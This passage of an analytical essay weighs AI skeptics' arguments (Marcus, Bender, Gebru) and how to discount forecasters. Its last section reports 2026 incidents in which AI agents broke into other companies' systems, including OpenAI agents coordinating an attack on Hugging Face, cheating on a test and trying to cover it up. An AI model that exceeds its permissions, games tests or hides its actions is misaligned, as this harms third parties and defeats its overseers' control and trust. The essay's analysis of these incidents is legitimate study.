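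Marcus's argument resembles the case for insuring a house, which makes sense even if a fire is very unlikely, because the premium is small compared with the loss. A worse forecasting record makes his argument stronger, so his mistakes are not a reason to ignore his advice. A listener who concludes from his past forecasts that he has a 50 percent chance of being wrong has ten times as much reason to prepare as he gave her.

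Newton's complaint was partly about readers, though. He admitted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but thought Marcus's arguments were very useful to people who do. Marcus answered that few skeptics are known for comforting anyone. Neither had evidence of what readers conclude. Willison (2024) summarises a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine kinds of skeptic, so Newton's first camp was certainly too crude. Field later found a link between doubting existing methods and worrying less about catastrophe, which fits Newton's suspicion but doesn't show that the doubt reduced the worry.

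Newton stood by his essay, and Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, answered again. He listed warnings that he thought events had confirmed, including one from 2022 that chatbots would play a part in people's deaths, for example by suicide. He also admitted a mistake. Programs had mastered Winograd schemas faster than he expected. (These are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".)

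He ended by arguing that any defence against superintelligence must begin with a realistic idea of how much time we have. His advice to prepare is good whether or not he is right about the technology. But he had often speculated that progress might slow for five years, and a government that relied on that timetable would have prepared more slowly. Progress did not slow in the two years that followed, so that government would now be behind.

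### Marcus's warnings in 2026

In October, Marcus (2026) again weighed the good of generative AI against its harm in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* He lists fake pornography of real people, phishing scams, disinformation, surveillance, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and a wave of hacking that some people called "Black October". On the benefits, he cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that many of those expected weren't appearing. Marcus thinks it "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has been a net detriment to society.

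He acknowledges that friends have got a lot out of AI, mainly for programming, and that its effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected. But he doesn't measure the harms and benefits in a common unit, so readers can't tell from his list which are greater. That February, in *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*, he had already said his best guess was that the technology would end up doing significantly more harm than good.

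Only a few items on the October list involve unreliability, though Marcus sometimes presents it as the whole problem. Many of the harms he describes happen when the software works. A fraudster writing phishing emails, for example, wants a model that does exactly what he asks.

Marcus thinks much larger disasters are possible too. In his boycott essay, he puts his "p(doom)" low and his "p(dystopia)" high, and warns of pathogens designed with AI, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that armies' use of unreliable systems may accidentally accelerate a war and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths.

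Such an accident wouldn't require a very capable machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system could do far less than a language model can, but its warnings fed into decisions about nuclear war, and a more trusting officer might have passed this one on. Doubts about AI's capabilities are therefore no reason to think that catastrophic AI risk is low, because the risk depends as much on which decisions people let the systems influence as on what the systems can do.

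### Bender, Gebru and Hanna

Bender has warned of harm for as long as she has criticized claims about language models. Her 2021 paper on stochastic parrots argued that the models absorb prejudices from their training text, and that collecting more text from the internet doesn't necessarily make the training data more representative. It also discussed the financial cost of training and its environmental impact. Her co-author Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, though Google said she had resigned. taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis* cites Gebru's earlier finding that facial recognition makes far more mistakes with women of colour than with white men.

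Bender wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google after Gebru did. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), the book calls AI a con that enriches certain people. It argues that the programs are not really intelligent, make more mistakes than companies admit, and depend on thousands of remote workers. It also finds no reason to think AI could cause an apocalypse.

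In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender explained why she calls talk of extinction a distraction. She thinks people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem are telling the same story, in which companies have built all-powerful machines or soon will. The press then asks only whether the machines will be good or bad. She thinks this sells the product and draws attention away from the companies. She wants laws on privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres, to protect people from other people who use AI.

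The claim that the warnings are marketing is disputed. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings of September 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies were preparing to go public, so if they were marketing, they failed badly. Marcus, however, believes that talk of doom has attracted investors over the past decade. Both may be right, since warnings that help a small company attract investors can alarm regulators once it has grown.

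Nobody in this dispute has measured whether talk of extinction takes attention away from other harms. Gebru made a similar complaint about national security in late 2026. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her view that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines push discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies into the background. This effect is plausible in newspapers, which have limited space, but less so in laws, because a rule that makes companies pay when their software breaks into someone's computers would help against both the cybercrime Bender warns about and the loss of control her opponents fear.

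Bender's warnings depend much less on her low opinion of the models than her dismissal of extinction risk does. A landlord can use a biased program to reject tenants whether or not the program understands language, and a data centre uses the same electricity either way. But she dismisses extinction because she considers the powerful machine a fiction, so she will need another reason if the models keep becoming more capable. Her case for regulating the companies will still stand.

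### What a discount does to a warning

If a failed prediction lowers trust in a commentator, it should lower the weight of both his warnings and his dismissals. In the example of 1,000 commentators, the listener began with a 50 percent estimate that the risk was serious. Suppose a commentator now warns of the risk instead of dismissing it. With the same invented numbers, a sound commentator has a 70 percent chance of warning when the risk is serious and a 10 percent chance when it isn't, while an unsound one has a 40 percent chance either way. If the listener's trust in him is 0.5, his warning raises her estimate to about 69 percent. If she knows about his error and her trust is 0.35, the warning raises her estimate to only about 63 percent.

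Marcus's failed predictions take 30 percent off the weight of both his dismissal of extinction risk and his warning that AI agents are dangerous. A reader who cites those errors against the dismissal but gives the warning full weight is applying the discount inconsistently.

Discounting critics' warnings too heavily also does harm. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, another reply to Newton, argues that people often exclude critics of a technology from the conversation until its harms are too obvious to ignore. Marcus has a good record of identifying faults in current products, so his warnings about such faults should lose little weight.

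The direction of a person's errors also matters. Marcus has tended to underestimate how quickly models improve, so he is likely to expect harms from models' mistakes to last longer than they will, and to underestimate harms that require very capable models. A reader who simply trusted him less would discount both kinds of warning, although the second probably deserves more weight than he gives it.

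| Warning | If systems make fewer mistakes | If systems become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| False answers in medicine, law or news | Weaker, unless people stop checking | People rely on them for harder questions |
| Bias against minorities | Weaker only if developers correct the bias itself | Stronger if systems make more decisions |
| Fraud, propaganda and fake images | Stronger | Stronger |
| Attacks on computer systems | Stronger | Stronger |
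| Accidental escalation of a war | Weaker for each decision | Stronger if armies hand over more decisions |
| Concentration of power in a few companies | Stronger | Stronger |

Greater reliability helps whoever is using the system, so it reduces accidents but increases deliberate harm. It does not necessarily reduce bias, because a program can be consistently unfair.

A discount is most useful for claims like one in Marcus's November essay. He grants that the models' reliability may be improving, but he also writes that nobody will be surprised if AI-written code caused a large Microsoft outage. He may be right, but until someone finds the cause, this is a guess that fits what he already believes, and it deserves very little weight.

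### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies' agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported that their agents had also broken into other companies' systems. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents planning the Hugging Face attack together and trying to cover it up. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that the count across the industry had risen to at least tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

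In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) treats these incidents as evidence of unreliability, arguing that the agents can't be trusted and that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. Eleven days earlier, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) had written that the "so-called rogue agents" actually do what they are programmed to do. The two descriptions are consistent only if being reliable at finishing a task is different from being reliable at staying within permissions while doing it.

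The agents at Hugging Face were alarmingly good at the task. They found a previously unknown security flaw, worked together and persisted. A less capable agent would have got stuck, as AutoGPT did, and Hugging Face would have been safer. Agents that were more reliable in the first sense would have made the attack more likely to succeed. These agents were unreliable in the second sense, which is very close to what AI safety researchers worry about in capable systems with poorly controlled aims. In his boycott essay, Marcus himself calls for a pause on AI that nobody can trust or "align" to human values.

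His comparison with a car supports this reading more than it supports his own. A more powerful engine doesn't improve a car's brakes, and it makes a car with bad brakes more dangerous.

Marcus would prefer deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. He points out that no search engine has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But that is because search engines lack the ability to hack websites, whether or not they are deterministic. A computer virus follows fixed instructions and can still do enormous damage. Making an agent deterministic wouldn't take away its abilities or its internet access.

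People who don't expect AI to seize power have reasonable grounds for reading less into the attack. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, notes that OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, and that the agents were trying to cheat on it and had no ambition of their own to take over the world. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and calls the agents' behaviour obedience, because they broke out to serve a goal people had given them. It concludes that responsibility stays with whoever sets the goals. By contrast, The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

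Cotra's fraction is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much more difficult the remaining steps would be. The point about obedience is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that disables a hospital's computers endangers patients just as much whether it was assigned its goal or chose it. Social Europe's argument is a good reason to hold companies liable, but not to expect fewer incidents.

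Management was also at fault. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist blames the people in charge, who he says encouraged the agents' behaviour and then stopped paying attention. The *New York Times* reported in September that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests, and that the executives had told them to keep the tests moving as fast as possible. This evidence fits well with Bender's demand that governments regulate companies. But it doesn't show that the machines' abilities were irrelevant, because poor monitoring of a weak model would have mattered much less.

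Marcus deserves credit for warning the US Senate in 2023 that programs which could write code and use the internet might have drastic security consequences that were hard to predict. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also correctly forecast more incidents of the same type. He saw this danger despite his low opinion of the models, though people who expected the models to become very capable saw it too.

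The two readings lead to different expectations. If the agents broke their limits because they make too many mistakes, better models should cause fewer incidents per million tasks, even without new safeguards. If the cause is great ability combined with poorly controlled aims, the rate will fall only when developers get better at controlling those aims, and the remaining incidents will tend to do more damage. The total of tens of thousands of incidents can't show which reading is right without the number of tasks the agents attempted.
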